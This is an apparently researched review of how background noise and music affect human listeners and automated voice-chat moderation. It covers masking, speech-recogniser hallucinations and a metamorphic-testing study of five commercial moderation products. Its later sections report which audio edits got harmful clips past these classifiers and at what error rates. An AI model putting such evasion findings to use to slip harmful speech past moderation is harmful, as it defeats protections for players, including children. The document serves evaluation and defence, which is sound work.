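Listeners can also hear speech sounds that are missing from the recording. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren used a recording of the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city." He replaced 120 milliseconds of it with a cough of the same length, removing the first "s" of "legislatures" and the parts of neighbouring sounds that might have given it away. Twenty students listened through headphones. Warren then gave them the sentence in writing and asked them to circle where the cough occurred and say whether it had completely replaced any sounds.

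Nineteen of the twenty students reported that every speech sound was present, and the other named the wrong sound as missing. Nobody located the cough correctly. Half of the students placed it outside the word "legislatures", and the median error was five phonemes. When Warren replaced the cough with a 1,000 Hz tone for another twenty students, all of them reported a complete sentence, and again nobody located the inserted sound correctly. Colleagues who knew that the "s" had been cut still heard it as clearly as the sounds around it.

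When Warren left the gap silent, the illusion vanished, and listeners noticed that a sound was missing and where it should have been. Warren suggested that listeners treat a silence as part of the speech because normally only the speaker can produce one, whereas a cough may be covering a sound that is still there. Adding a sound to damaged speech can therefore make it easier to follow. *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* cites an experiment by Powers and Wilcox in which filling 333-millisecond gaps in sentences with noise raised intelligibility by 15%. Miller and Licklider had found no such improvement for lists of isolated words, which provide much less context. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* (2026) found that noise in the gaps helped in all five of the speech collections it tested. The benefit was much larger when listeners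 did not have a small set of possible words to choose from.

For listeners to restore a missing speech sound, the added sound must be one that could plausibly have masked it. According to *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech*, it must be at least as loud as the missing sound and cover similar frequencies. The paper describes work by Samuel in which white noise helped listeners restore hissing consonants such as "s" better than a pure tone did, while a tone worked better for vowels. White noise worked better overall. Music has both tonal and noisy parts, so how well it supports restoration probably depends on which part coincides with which speech sound.

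When several words fit, context determines which one people hear. Warren describes an unpublished study by Sherman in which a cough came before "ite". In a sentence about snarling dogs, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight". Brain recordings suggest that expectation acts before people are aware of the word. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* found that the auditory cortex restored the missing sound in real time, and that earlier activity in the left frontal cortex predicted which word people would report.

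Restoration also depends on attention. Raghavan and colleagues found that the brain represented the hidden speech sounds of the voice that patients were following, after a short delay, but not those of the voice they were ignoring. Restoration also matters for testimony about abuse, because a player who expects insults from an opponent could sincerely report hearing a slur that noise had covered, or one that the opponent never said.

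### Two ways a masker interferes

Brungart's *Informational and energetic masking effects in multitalker speech perception* distinguishes two types of masking. In energetic masking, part of the speech becomes inaudible because the masker has energy in the same frequency region at the same time. In informational masking, the listener can hear both sounds but can't separate them. Turning up the speech helps with energetic masking because it creates more glimpses, which are moments and frequency regions where the speech is stronger than the masker. Informational masking depends more on how similar the sounds are.

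*Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers* (Brungart, 2001) tested how well people could follow one phrase while a single competing phrase played at different levels. They did best when one talker was male and the other female, and worst when the same person spoke both phrases. Their scores generally levelled off below 0 dB. If energetic masking had been the main problem, scores should have kept falling as the competing phrase's power increased. In some conditions, scores improved as the phrase they were following became quieter, apparently because the difference in loudness helped them tell the two phrases apart.

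Steady noise, competing voices and instrumental music therefore cause different problems. Steady noise has no words or pitch that a listener could mistake for the speaker's, so nearly all of its effect is energetic. It leaves no gaps in which to hear the speech, and it interferes most when it covers the same frequencies. A single competing voice leaves gaps, which is why people with normal hearing usually understand speech better against one other voice than against noise at the same SNR. Brungart, Iyer and colleagues add in *Interactions between listening effort and masker type* that separating two voices may take more attention. As more voices join, they fill each other's pauses, and the mixture increasingly resembles steady noise.

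Music without vocals should fall between noise and a competing voice in how it masks speech. It has no words for listeners to confuse with the speech, so it should cause less informational masking than a competing voice. At the same SNR, a sparse piano piece should mask less of a spoken threat than distorted guitars, because the piano leaves long gaps between notes while the guitars can fill the frequency range of speech almost continuously. Vocals add some of the confusion that a competing talker causes, especially if the singer's voice resembles the speaker's. These are predictions based on how masking works, and a listener's familiarity with the music could also change the result.

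### Speech reception thresholds

A speech reception threshold (SRT) is the SNR at which listeners understand half of the sentences. A lower threshold means they tolerate a stronger masker. Since people understand sentences easily at 0 dB, their threshold under such conditions must be below that. The exact threshold depends on the sentences, the voice and the masker, so researchers often report how much it shifts when conditions change. The following figures come from Bronkhorst's review.

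| Condition | Shift in threshold |
|---|---|
| The masker fluctuates in level instead of staying steady | up to 10 dB lower |
| The speech and masker come from different directions | up to 10 dB lower |
| The speech and masker occupy different frequencies | up to 5 dB lower |
| The room has strong echoes | up to 10 dB higher |
| The listener has moderate hearing loss | up to 10 dB higher |
| The listener learned the language after the age of 14 | 4–5 dB higher |

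Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, so in the most favourable case a fluctuating masker needs ten times the power of a steady one to reduce intelligibility to the same level. How well people understand a clip therefore depends on more than its SNR. The benefits don't simply add up, because some of these factors interact.

Fluctuations in the maskers help listeners less when the maskers are easy to confuse with the target speech. In a 2008 experiment by Marrone and colleagues, three people of the same sex spoke similar sentences from the same place. Listeners reached their threshold only when the target voice was about 2–3 dB stronger than the maskers, even though ordinary speech is full of pauses.

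Some sentences are also harder to understand in noise than others. Van Rooij and Plomp tested a set designed to be equally difficult and found that the thresholds of individual sentences differed by up to 4 dB, so the same song at the same level could leave one threat clear and make another hard to follow.

### Who loses the words first

Hearing loss can cancel the advantage that a fluctuating masker gives other listeners. People with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, have particular difficulty. *The Intelligibility of Interrupted Speech* explains that they receive less detail about frequency and timing, so even the speech that the masker leaves uncovered is degraded. A person with hearing loss may miss an insult that other players in the same voice chat hear clearly.

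Second-language listeners have a smaller but still considerable disadvantage. Mayo, Florentine and Buus found that people who learned a second language before age six had thresholds similar to those of native listeners. People who learned it after 14 had a disadvantage of 4–5 dB, which Bronkhorst equates to tripling the number of competing talkers. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* reports that non-native listeners also restore missing sounds, but not in the same way as native listeners.

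Many players of online games are children, so the listener's age matters. Adults understand speech better in noise that rises and falls than in steady noise, because they catch glimpses of the speech when the noise drops. According to *Masked Speech Recognition in School-Age Children*, recent studies show that school-age children benefit less than adults from these glimpses when the competing sound is one or two other voices. An adult reviewer may therefore overestimate how much of a noisy clip a child understood.

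Context helps listeners much less when they don't know a word. Slurs, coded names and extremist jargon are close to nonsense words for someone who has never heard them. By Bronkhorst's estimates, listeners have a 20% chance of recovering a hidden sound in a nonsense word and a 50% chance in a real one. Regular members of a group know its vocabulary, so they should understand more of the same recording than outsiders, including outside moderators.

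At a low enough SNR, listeners hear too little of the speech to fill in the rest from context. The Speech Intelligibility Index falls to zero when the SNR is −15 dB or lower in every frequency band. A steady masker at that level leaves practically no glimpses of the speech, but one with the same average power and gaps can still let listeners hear whole syllables.

Inattention can have a similar effect even when every word is audible. In another of Cherry's experiments, people heard a different message in each ear and repeated one of them aloud. They always recognised normal speech in the other ear as speech, and nearly always noticed when a man's voice changed to a woman's. But they couldn't identify any of its words or be sure that it was English, and they didn't notice when the message changed to German. Later experiments showed that people take in some of what they ignore, such as their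 own name. Someone concentrating on a game could therefore miss general abuse in the background but notice an insult that includes their name.

### Recognising abuse without every word

Most of these experiments count correctly repeated words or sentences, but a listener can recognise a threat without catching every word. Suppose a threat contains three words that would each reveal it as a threat, and a listener has a 50% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the listener has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of catching at least one, despite repeating only half of those words on average. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one loud drum fill could cover all three words, and catching the first makes the others easier to guess.

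By the same arithmetic, listeners are less likely to understand speech when its meaning depends on a combination of words. If all three words are necessary, the probability of catching them falls to 12.5%. A masker should therefore obscure bullying and grooming, which rarely depend on a single word, sooner than a shouted slur. Losing a small word can also make harmless speech sound abusive. For example, "I would never hurt her" becomes a threat if a drumbeat covers "never".

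Listeners can repeat speech correctly without understanding it, so a perfect intelligibility score can overstate how much they understood. Cherry's listeners repeated one message while another played in the other ear. They got every word right but sometimes had very little idea what the message was about, especially if the subject was difficult.

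## How inserted sound leads detectors to err

A listener who misses a word under a drum fill can often work it out from the rest of the sentence. An automated detector is less able to recover because it processes a clip in stages, and each stage receives only the output of the one before. A text classifier, for example, receives the transcript but not the audio. In the earlier twelve-second clip, where one player threatens another over battle music, the detector can make errors at every stage.

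### From the mixture to the wrong text

Speech recognisers usually start by converting the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of frequency bands and time slices. Music adds energy to the same grid, and where it is stronger than the voice, the cells mostly reflect the music. A held note can leave a horizontal stripe like those of a vowel, and a drum hit can leave a vertical one like the burst of a "t". The grid doesn't show which source produced each stripe, so the recogniser has to separate them using patterns it learned in training.

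If the system uses voice activity detection, music can cause the detector to discard a quiet threat as background or keep music as speech. The detector may also cut the recording in the wrong place. For example, if it removes the first word of "Don't shoot him", the speech recogniser will receive only "shoot him", which reverses the meaning.

The choice of voice detector matters a great deal. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) took short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds around and over the speech. Whisper's word error rate on the altered recordings was 112.0%. It fell to 75.4% when the WebRTC voice detector filtered the audio first, and to 10.8% when Silero did. Most of the error without filtering probably came from words that Whisper invented during the added sounds,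 so the experiment mainly shows how well each detector removed non-speech. It doesn't show how much speech they removed by mistake.

The recogniser can then delete a word, substitute another or insert one that nobody said. These invented examples show how each error can change the decision.

| Spoken | Transcript | Error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll hurt you tonight | I'll you tonight | deletion | miss |
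| I'll hurt you tonight | I'll call you tonight | substitution | miss |
| Don't shoot him | Shoot him | deletion | false alarm |
| See you tonight | See you die tonight | insertion | false alarm |

In all four cases the text classifier could be working perfectly. "I'll call you tonight" is a harmless sentence, so even a better text classifier would pass it. The substitution is harder for a human reviewer to notice than the deletion, because the sentence remains fluent. These errors matter for commercial moderation because Wang and colleagues believe, based on how commercial products behave, that most of the products work from transcripts.

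### What an average error rate hides

Word error rate counts inserted words as errors but divides only by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. It also gives every word the same weight. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clips of 20 words each, and 100 of the 20,000 words are slurs or threats. A recogniser that misses all 100 has a word error rate only half a percentage point higher than one that gets them all right. An engineer comparing 4.5% with 5.0% might consider the two equally good, although one is useless for moderation. Scoring choices unrelated to harm can change the score much more. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), counting punctuation as part of the text lowered accuracy by about ten points for two recognisers that don't write punctuation.

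Harmful words may also be more likely than the average word to be transcribed wrongly. When the sound is unclear, a modern recogniser relies more on which words usually occur together in its training text. Slurs, coded names and extremist slang are probably rare there, so the recogniser is more likely to output an ordinary word that sounds similar. This would help explain Ivry and Watanabe's finding that transcripts with fewer than 2% of words wrong still weakened the evidence of harm considerably.

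The number of harmful words in a clip also affects the risk of a miss. Suppose each harmful word survives transcription with probability 0.6, and one surviving word is enough for the system to flag the clip. If the words survive or vanish independently, the probability of a miss with n harmful words is:

P(miss) = (1 − 0.6)ⁿ

The system misses 40% of clips with one harmful word but only 6.4% of clips with three, so by this calculation it catches a long tirade much more easily than a single slur.

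The independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for listeners, since loud music can cover several words at once. A recogniser may also use a word it got wrong as context for the next, and if a speaker repeats a slur that isn't in its vocabulary, it may miss the slur every time. Suppose the music is quiet in half the clips, where each word is recognised with probability 0.9, and loud in the other half, where the probability is 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the system now misses 17.2% of clips with three harmful words, nearly three times the share it would miss if errors were independent.

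| How the words survive | Misses with one harmful word | Misses with three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 6.4% |
| Independently within each clip, but half the clips have loud music | 40% | 17.2% |
| All together or not at all | 40% | 40% |

Classifiers, like listeners, more easily miss harm that depends on a combination of words. If the classifier needs all three words, and each has an independent 60% chance of surviving, it misses 78.4% of the clips (1 − 0.6³). The calculation leaves out the classifier's threshold. In practice, one surviving word may raise the score, but not enough to flag the clip.

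### Errors without a transcript

A direct audio classifier can fail even when every word could be transcribed. It learns to handle only sounds that resemble its training data, so a threat over an unfamiliar kind of music can score closer to a harmless clip. A low score doesn't show what caused the error, so the cause is harder to find than in a transcript-based detector, where an engineer can read a bad transcript and see which word is missing.

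Ba and colleagues' classifier, ToxiAlert, first passes the waveform through wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. One small classifier then estimates whether the harm lies in the words, the tone or both, and another chooses the category of harm. Both use the output of wav2vec 2.0, so music that distorts this output can affect both judgements. Speech recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 cope with noise much worse than Whisper does, but that weakness may not carry over fully to ToxiAlert, because Ba and colleagues trained the network further for a different task.

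Added sound can also hide tone of voice while leaving the words clear. Detecting a sexual or menacing tone depends on features such as pitch, loudness, pace and breathiness. Breath noise is weak, so even moderate background noise can cover it, and a melody adds its own pitches. A listener may still recognise the tone by separating the voice from the music, but a classifier that hasn't learned to do this has only the mixture to work from. A classifier could also make the opposite error and mistake an eerie soundtrack behind a calm narrator for a frightening delivery. These are predictions based on how such classifiers work, and they matter most for the ToxiAlert-Bench clips that are harmful only in their delivery.

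Training labels that come from transcripts can make a classifier worse specifically on noisy audio. Speech recognition software will miss more threats under music than in quiet recordings, so more of the threats under music will be labeled "harmless". A classifier could learn that music is a sign of harmless audio, and it would then systematically err toward that label when music is present.

### How recognisers cope with noise

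OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of multilingual audio. *Speech Robust Bench* compared that year's large version with other speech recognisers in 114 scenarios and found it the most robust on average to changes in the audio that were not designed to fool a model. The benchmark measures how much the word error rate rises when a recording gets worse, adjusted for the loss of sound quality. With environmental noise, the adjusted rise was 3.1 for Whisper, 4.2 for a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet and 19.0 for the large wav2vec 2.0 model.

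Distant-microphone recordings of real dinner parties and meetings were far harder, with a figure of 40.9 for Whisper. These combine competing voices, echo and casual speech, much like a voice chat with several people in a room. Whisper's figure for environmental noise also rose to 12.3 for Spanish. Larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made little difference. Canary, another NVIDIA model, topped a public leaderboard for general accuracy but ranked fifth in average robustness.

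*Speech Robust Bench* used environmental noise at SNRs of 10 dB and above, so it doesn't cover the range around 0 dB, where people still understand sentences easily and a gap between people and machines would matter most. A test in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), the report on two newer NVIDIA models, goes lower. The developers added music and noise to read audiobooks and measured these word error rates:

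| SNR | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Canary-1B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

When the speech and the masker had equal power, both models got about 19 words in 20 right. Canary did slightly better at 25 dB than on almost clean speech, where its error rate was 2.18%. The developers suggest that it benefited from the background noise in its training data. Error rates rose steeply only when the masker had more power than the speech. By this measure, ordinary background music shouldn't stop a current recogniser from transcribing most of a threat.

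Audiobooks are an easy test, though, and sound little like people threatening each other in a game. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured a word error rate of 3.5% on audiobooks for Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model. The rate was 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which people often mix several languages in a sentence, and 34.5% on speech recordings with added noise. The type of speech clearly made a large difference, but the gap between the last two figures doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the clips were different.

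Noise causes the most errors in small models, especially in languages with less training data. The smallest Whisper model in *ASR Under Noise* (2025) was given extra training on clean Javanese, but its word error rate was still about 60% on clean speech and 101% at 0 dB, which means more errors than words spoken. A platform that transcribes millions of conversations has a financial reason to use a small model, so the best published results may not describe the recogniser it uses.

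*Novel Speech Recognition Systems Applied to Forensics within Child Exploitation* (2023) compared two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, in seven languages for use in investigations of child sexual exploitation. Whisper's average word error rate ranged from 11.3% for Spanish to 24.9% for French, and its advantage over wav2vec 2.0 was greatest in the worst acoustic conditions. The collection made for the project was synthetic speech in clean and noisy versions, so the results are only an indirect guide to performance on seized recordings.

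### People against machines

Until about 2020, researchers generally assumed that people recognised speech much better than machines. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) tested that assumption with native listeners of British English. The listeners and four recognisers transcribed sentences in steady noise or pub noise at several signal-to-noise ratios, and some speakers wore face masks. The people beat the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and the base version of Whisper. Whisper large beat the people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The sentences gave few clues to the next word, so Whisper hadn't simply guessed the words from context.

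De Oliveira and colleagues later compared 20 listeners with newer recognisers. They used 30 recordings, averaging 11 seconds, with SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. Each listener transcribed three clean recordings, three noisy ones and others that software had denoised. The table shows word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate).

| | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
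| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Human listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

The strongest recognisers lost less accuracy than people did. Part of the human loss may reflect the difficulty of remembering and typing several loosely connected sentences, although listeners could pause and replay the audio. The scoring also slightly favours Whisper, because de Oliveira and colleagues counted negative word accuracy as zero. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, which can push its accuracy far below zero. The worst score in their wider set of denoised recordings was −2,061%, or more than 21 errors for each word spoken. A moderation system using such a transcript would have no comparable correction.

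People do better than the models in other tests. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition with sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable English sentences, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its speech reception threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German. In rooms with echo, the gap between people and the model was at least 5.9 dB. However, Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the model could outperform people with normal hearing on US English without echo, based on the difference between the languages.

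General audio-language models are particularly weak at handling competing speech. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), models had to recover information from a background voice while another person spoke in the foreground. When the background voice was 8 dB stronger, three paid listeners recovered 98.5% of the information on average, while the best-performing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered 62.5%. When it was 8 dB weaker, the listeners and Gemini both recovered only about 15.5%. With only three listeners, the human figures are rough, but the gap at +8 dB is too wide to dismiss. Two of the models also gave more unsupported answers on harder audio, because they missed more information and admitted missing it less often. An audio-language model used as a safety judge could therefore miss a threat spoken under other voices, even when a person would easily understand it.

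People and machines also make different mistakes. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a comparison on Arabic sentences in noise, sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of words and inserted 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and inserted 19%. The University of Zurich describes a similar pattern in Patman and Chodroff's study, where listeners tended to write down fragments when unsure, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, and Whisper wrote complete sentences, filling the gaps with wrong information. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) found that even where Whisper matched listeners' accuracy on second-language speech, its answers differed from theirs, especially at low SNRs.

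These differences matter more for moderation than a few points of accuracy. Reviewers can see that audio needs another listen when the transcript has a gap or a string of gibberish, but not when it has a fluent wrong sentence. A moderation system could treat low recogniser confidence as a warning, but only if that confidence falls when the recogniser fills a gap with guessed words.

The best recognisers now do well enough that difficult audio alone can't explain every miss. If a product misses a threat at an SNR where both people and Parakeet would recognise nearly every word, the more likely causes are a weaker recogniser, a lost key word or an error in a later stage of the system. Wang and colleagues found that edited clips could get past all five commercial products they tested.

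### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser can produce text when there is no speech, which researchers call hallucination. In Whisper, one part of the network represents the sound, and another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one piece at a time, using both the sound and the text so far. The decoder works much like a language model, so when the sound gives little evidence of speech, it can still produce a fluent sentence from patterns in its training text. Whisper also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech and normally uses this to discard text, but the estimate comes from the same decoder and is often wrong.

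Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of environmental sound, artificial noise and silence. They left out music because they couldn't reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files, and some of this text was obscene and threatening. "Thank you" accounted for about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth, which suggests that the model had learned them from video subtitles. But about a third of the outputs appeared only once, so no list of familiar phrases could cover them all.

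Later tests found even higher rates. Zolkepli reports that the same model wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips. Some of those words might be real lyrics if any of the clips contained singing, but the model also wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 other clips labelled as containing no voices. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% on their own set of non-speech audio. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) left Whisper's standard no-speech filter on and still found invented text in 44.25% of one set of environmental sounds and 76.08% of a set of city sounds.

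These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different sounds, clip lengths and filters. Length alone has a large effect. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same sounds, the rate varied from 11.6% to 62.3%, and the invented text often changed too. The city sounds last up to four seconds, which *Calm-Whisper* (2025) compares to a typical pause in a call centre conversation. Real conversations can therefore contain stretches that can lead to invented text.

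Other recognisers have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four recognisers on noise-only files, and they produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files. Sound around speech can also cause hallucination. Barański and colleagues added sounds to speech in one experiment and detected invented or repeated text in about a fifth of the recordings. Whether the sound overlapped the speech made little difference, so the main trigger was the non-speech audio before or after the speech.

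Much of this behaviour doesn't appear in standard test collections because their makers have already cut the recordings down to speech. Zolkepli searched about 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words where a voice detector found no speech. The share of clips that qualified was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the spoken parts, and 54.70% in AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube clips. A platform that chooses a recogniser by its score on speech-only clips may not know what text the recogniser will produce when users leave their microphones open.

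Text invented by a speech recogniser can turn harmless audio into a false alarm. For example, game music might reach the microphone while a player says nothing, and the recogniser might transcribe it as a threat. The text classifier would then correctly flag the transcript as threatening, and the player would be accused of saying words that nobody said. A moderator who reads only the transcript would probably confirm the accusation. Checking the original audio would reveal the mistake, if the platform still has it.

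The best-known evidence of harmful invented text comes from speech, not noise. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), whose results Zolkepli summarises, used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, so the errors fell more heavily on people whose condition makes them pause.

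Together these figures imply about 380 harmful inventions per 100,000 transcripts. That number can't be used to estimate false alarms in voice chat. Pauses, a symptom of aphasia, raise the rate, and an invented association or false claim of authority wouldn't necessarily break a platform's rules. On the other hand, music and game sounds between utterances could make the rate higher in voice chat. Nobody appears to have measured how often invented text causes a moderation system to wrongly flag someone, although false alarms do more harm as a platform checks more speech.

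Invented text can also cause misses. If a masker hides a threat and the recogniser outputs "thanks for watching" in its place, the text classifier receives a polite phrase. The most common inventions are ordinary phrases, so they are more likely to conceal harmful speech than to create a false alarm.

Making a recogniser less likely to invent text can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained further on Malay speech and on audio without speech. It produced text for only 9.3% of the voice-free sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the model it was built from, and produced no text for 58.0% of clips with a repeated word or phrase. This is a problem for moderation because people often repeat insults and chants.

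Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala faced the same conflict when they changed Whisper's internal calculations without retraining it. Applying the change to every clip nearly eliminated invented text on the environmental sounds, but in a development test on clean audiobooks it made Whisper reject 9.69% of clips as containing no speech. When they applied the change only to clips that Whisper had already classified as possibly empty, the share of rejected speech fell to 1.85%, but more invented text remained. Whisper may be more likely to classify masked speech as empty than a clean audiobook, so it could reject more speech in the recordings where the words matter most for moderation.

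## Added noise tested on moderation products

How much harmful speech a complete moderation product misses in noise depends on its text classifier and threshold as well as its speech recogniser's error rate. Only one published study, a September 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, appears to have measured this on commercial products. They describe MTAM, a framework they used to test five products on harmful clips, first unedited and then with random noise or one of a dozen other changes.

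### Testing without an answer key

Testing a detector normally requires knowing the right answer for every input. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and in moderation the oracle is usually a group of people who label each clip. Relabelling every clip after each edit is expensive, since applying 13 edits to 100 clips produces 1,300 new ones.

Metamorphic testing avoids most of this work by comparing the software's outputs with each other. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a given way. For example, sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so a tester can find errors in a calculator without knowing the sine of any angle. For a detector f, a harmful clip x and an edit t that preserves the clip's meaning, MTAM uses this relation:

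if f(x) = harmful, then f(t(x)) = harmful

A product fails the test if it flags a clip but labels the noisy version harmless. Wang and colleagues count the second label as the error because the original sentence is harmful.

The test is only fair if people can still recognise the harm. If noise covers a threat completely, "harmless" is a reasonable answer, but the test counts it as an error. The test also can't reveal harmful clips that the product missed before any edit, and it doesn't cover harmless clips that the product flags because of noise.

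The same lead author had used the method on other media. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested three commercial text filters with eleven kinds of change to written messages. For the worst combination of change and category, the filters missed 51% to 83.9% of the altered messages, depending on the company. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to pictures of text, testing five products with 21 kinds of change. In *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the products had to combine information from text, images or sound to recognise the harm. Error rates reached 100% in some of the image tests and some of the combined-media tests.

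The written equivalent of inserted noise is a stray symbol in the middle of a word. In tests on abusive messages, this change got past one of the three text filters 57.1% of the time, another 2.2% of the time, and the third never. The 2023 text study attributes the commercial filters' advantage over academic models to rules that clean up the text first, and cites a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters. A program can't remove noise from a waveform as cleanly as it can delete an asterisk from a word.

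In the audio study, Wang and colleagues cite the same patent to explain why commercial products made fewer errors than an academic model. But the patent concerns text, and a transcript-based detector has text only after speech recognition. The patented method could help with a badly spelled transcript, but it doesn't explain how a product recognises words under noise.

### Where the edits came from

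To find out how people alter harmful audio, the team collected 2,000 clips from four video and messaging platforms. Twenty annotators, all proficient in English and Chinese, judged whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it to get past moderation, and how. The 1,603 clips that passed this check came in similar numbers from the four platforms and included live streams, gaming, pranks and voice messages. Of these, 54.1% were in English.

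Wang and colleagues derived their 14 metamorphic relations, including one for added noise, from the altered clips and earlier research. They don't report how many clips contained added noise, so the pilot doesn't establish how common the practice is. Noise may have made the list mainly because researchers already used it in tests. The text study, by contrast, gave a percentage for every kind of change, and inserted characters accounted for 13.2% of the deliberately altered messages.

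The pilot also can't show how common altered audio is in general, because the team set out to collect altered clips. That is why the 80% figure in the audio study is so much higher than the rates in the text and image studies. In the text study, annotators found 1,476 toxic messages in a random sample of 2,000 from existing collections, and judged that someone had deliberately altered 121 of the toxic messages, or about one in twelve. In the image study, they judged 240 of 5,000 images both toxic and deliberately altered.

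The description of the audio pilot also contradicts itself. One passage describes the clips as recordings from real users, but another describes some of them as everyday text messages converted into synthetic speech. If the researchers converted those messages, the resulting clips are not evidence of how users alter recordings.

The researchers then searched systematically for a suitable strength for each edit. They required edits to be realistic and keep the meaning, and they describe an ideal relation as one in which people give the original and edited clips the same label but the software doesn't. They don't say whether the products' answers influenced the chosen strengths. If they did, the edits would be closer to a black-box attack than to heuristic edits, and the error rates would probably be higher than someone adding noise on a hunch would cause.

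### From seed clips to an error rate

The team took harmful sentences from text collections and converted them to audio with text-to-speech software. The English sentences came from social media comments and sexual chats, and the Chinese ones from insults, spam messages and pornographic novels. The team tested Gladia and AssemblyAI on English clips, and Baidu, Tencent and Nextdata on Chinese ones.

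The categories were abuse or insults, sexual content and, for the Chinese products only, spam. Tencent had no function for detecting insults, which left 12 combinations of product and category. The team also tested an academic model on English abuse and sexual content. This was probably Roblox's open voice classifier, the only model they name when describing retraining.

Each combination started with 100 unedited clips. A clip that the product flagged became a seed clip, and the number of seed clips ranged from 33 to 99. The researchers edited the seed clips, submitted them again and calculated the error finding rate (EFR):

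EFR = (edited clips labelled harmless / all edited clips) × 100%

The EFR is the percentage of the harmful clips a product flagged before the edit that it misses afterward, not the percentage of all harmful clips it misses. A product that flagged only one of 100 harmful clips, and flagged it again after the edit, would have an EFR of 0% despite missing 99% of the harmful audio.

### What noise changed

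The headline figures, which cover all the edits together, are 38.6% for Gladia, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent, an average of about 32%. Noise alone averaged about 11% on the same basis.

| Category | EFR of each commercial product under noise | Academic model |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse or insults | 0%, 1.2%, 5.2%, 7.6% | 18.1% |
| Sexual content | 1.0%, 1.7%, 6.7%, 21.2%, 26.8% | 26.8% |
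| Spam | 6.7%, 23.1%, 38.0% | not tested |

The median of the 12 commercial results for added noise is 6.7%. Nine of the other twelve edits had a higher median. The products missed some other signal effects far more often, and in a few combinations a product missed every edited clip. Added noise therefore poorly represents altered audio in general, and the headline averages greatly overstate the effect of noise.

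Wang and colleagues also ran optimised attacks on academic models. Attacks with full access to a model's internals reached EFRs of 79.1% to 90.5%, compared with 57.2% in English and 41.4% in Chinese for MTAM's edits taken together. Attacks that used only a model's outputs reached 10.5% to 35.0%, though the researchers had limited how many rounds these attacks could run.

With noise added, one product tested on all three Chinese categories missed 1.2% of its seed clips for insults, 26.8% for sexual content and 38.0% for spam. Because the product and the noise procedure were the same, the difference must come from the sentences or from how the product judges each category. Insults often contain several words that each reveal the harm, while spam depends more on the combination of an offer, a price and a way to get in touch, so losing a single word matters more in spam. The spam clips may also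 have started closer to the threshold for flagging, as the product flagged only half of them without noise. This doesn't explain the result for sexual content, where the product flagged 97 of 100 unedited clips.

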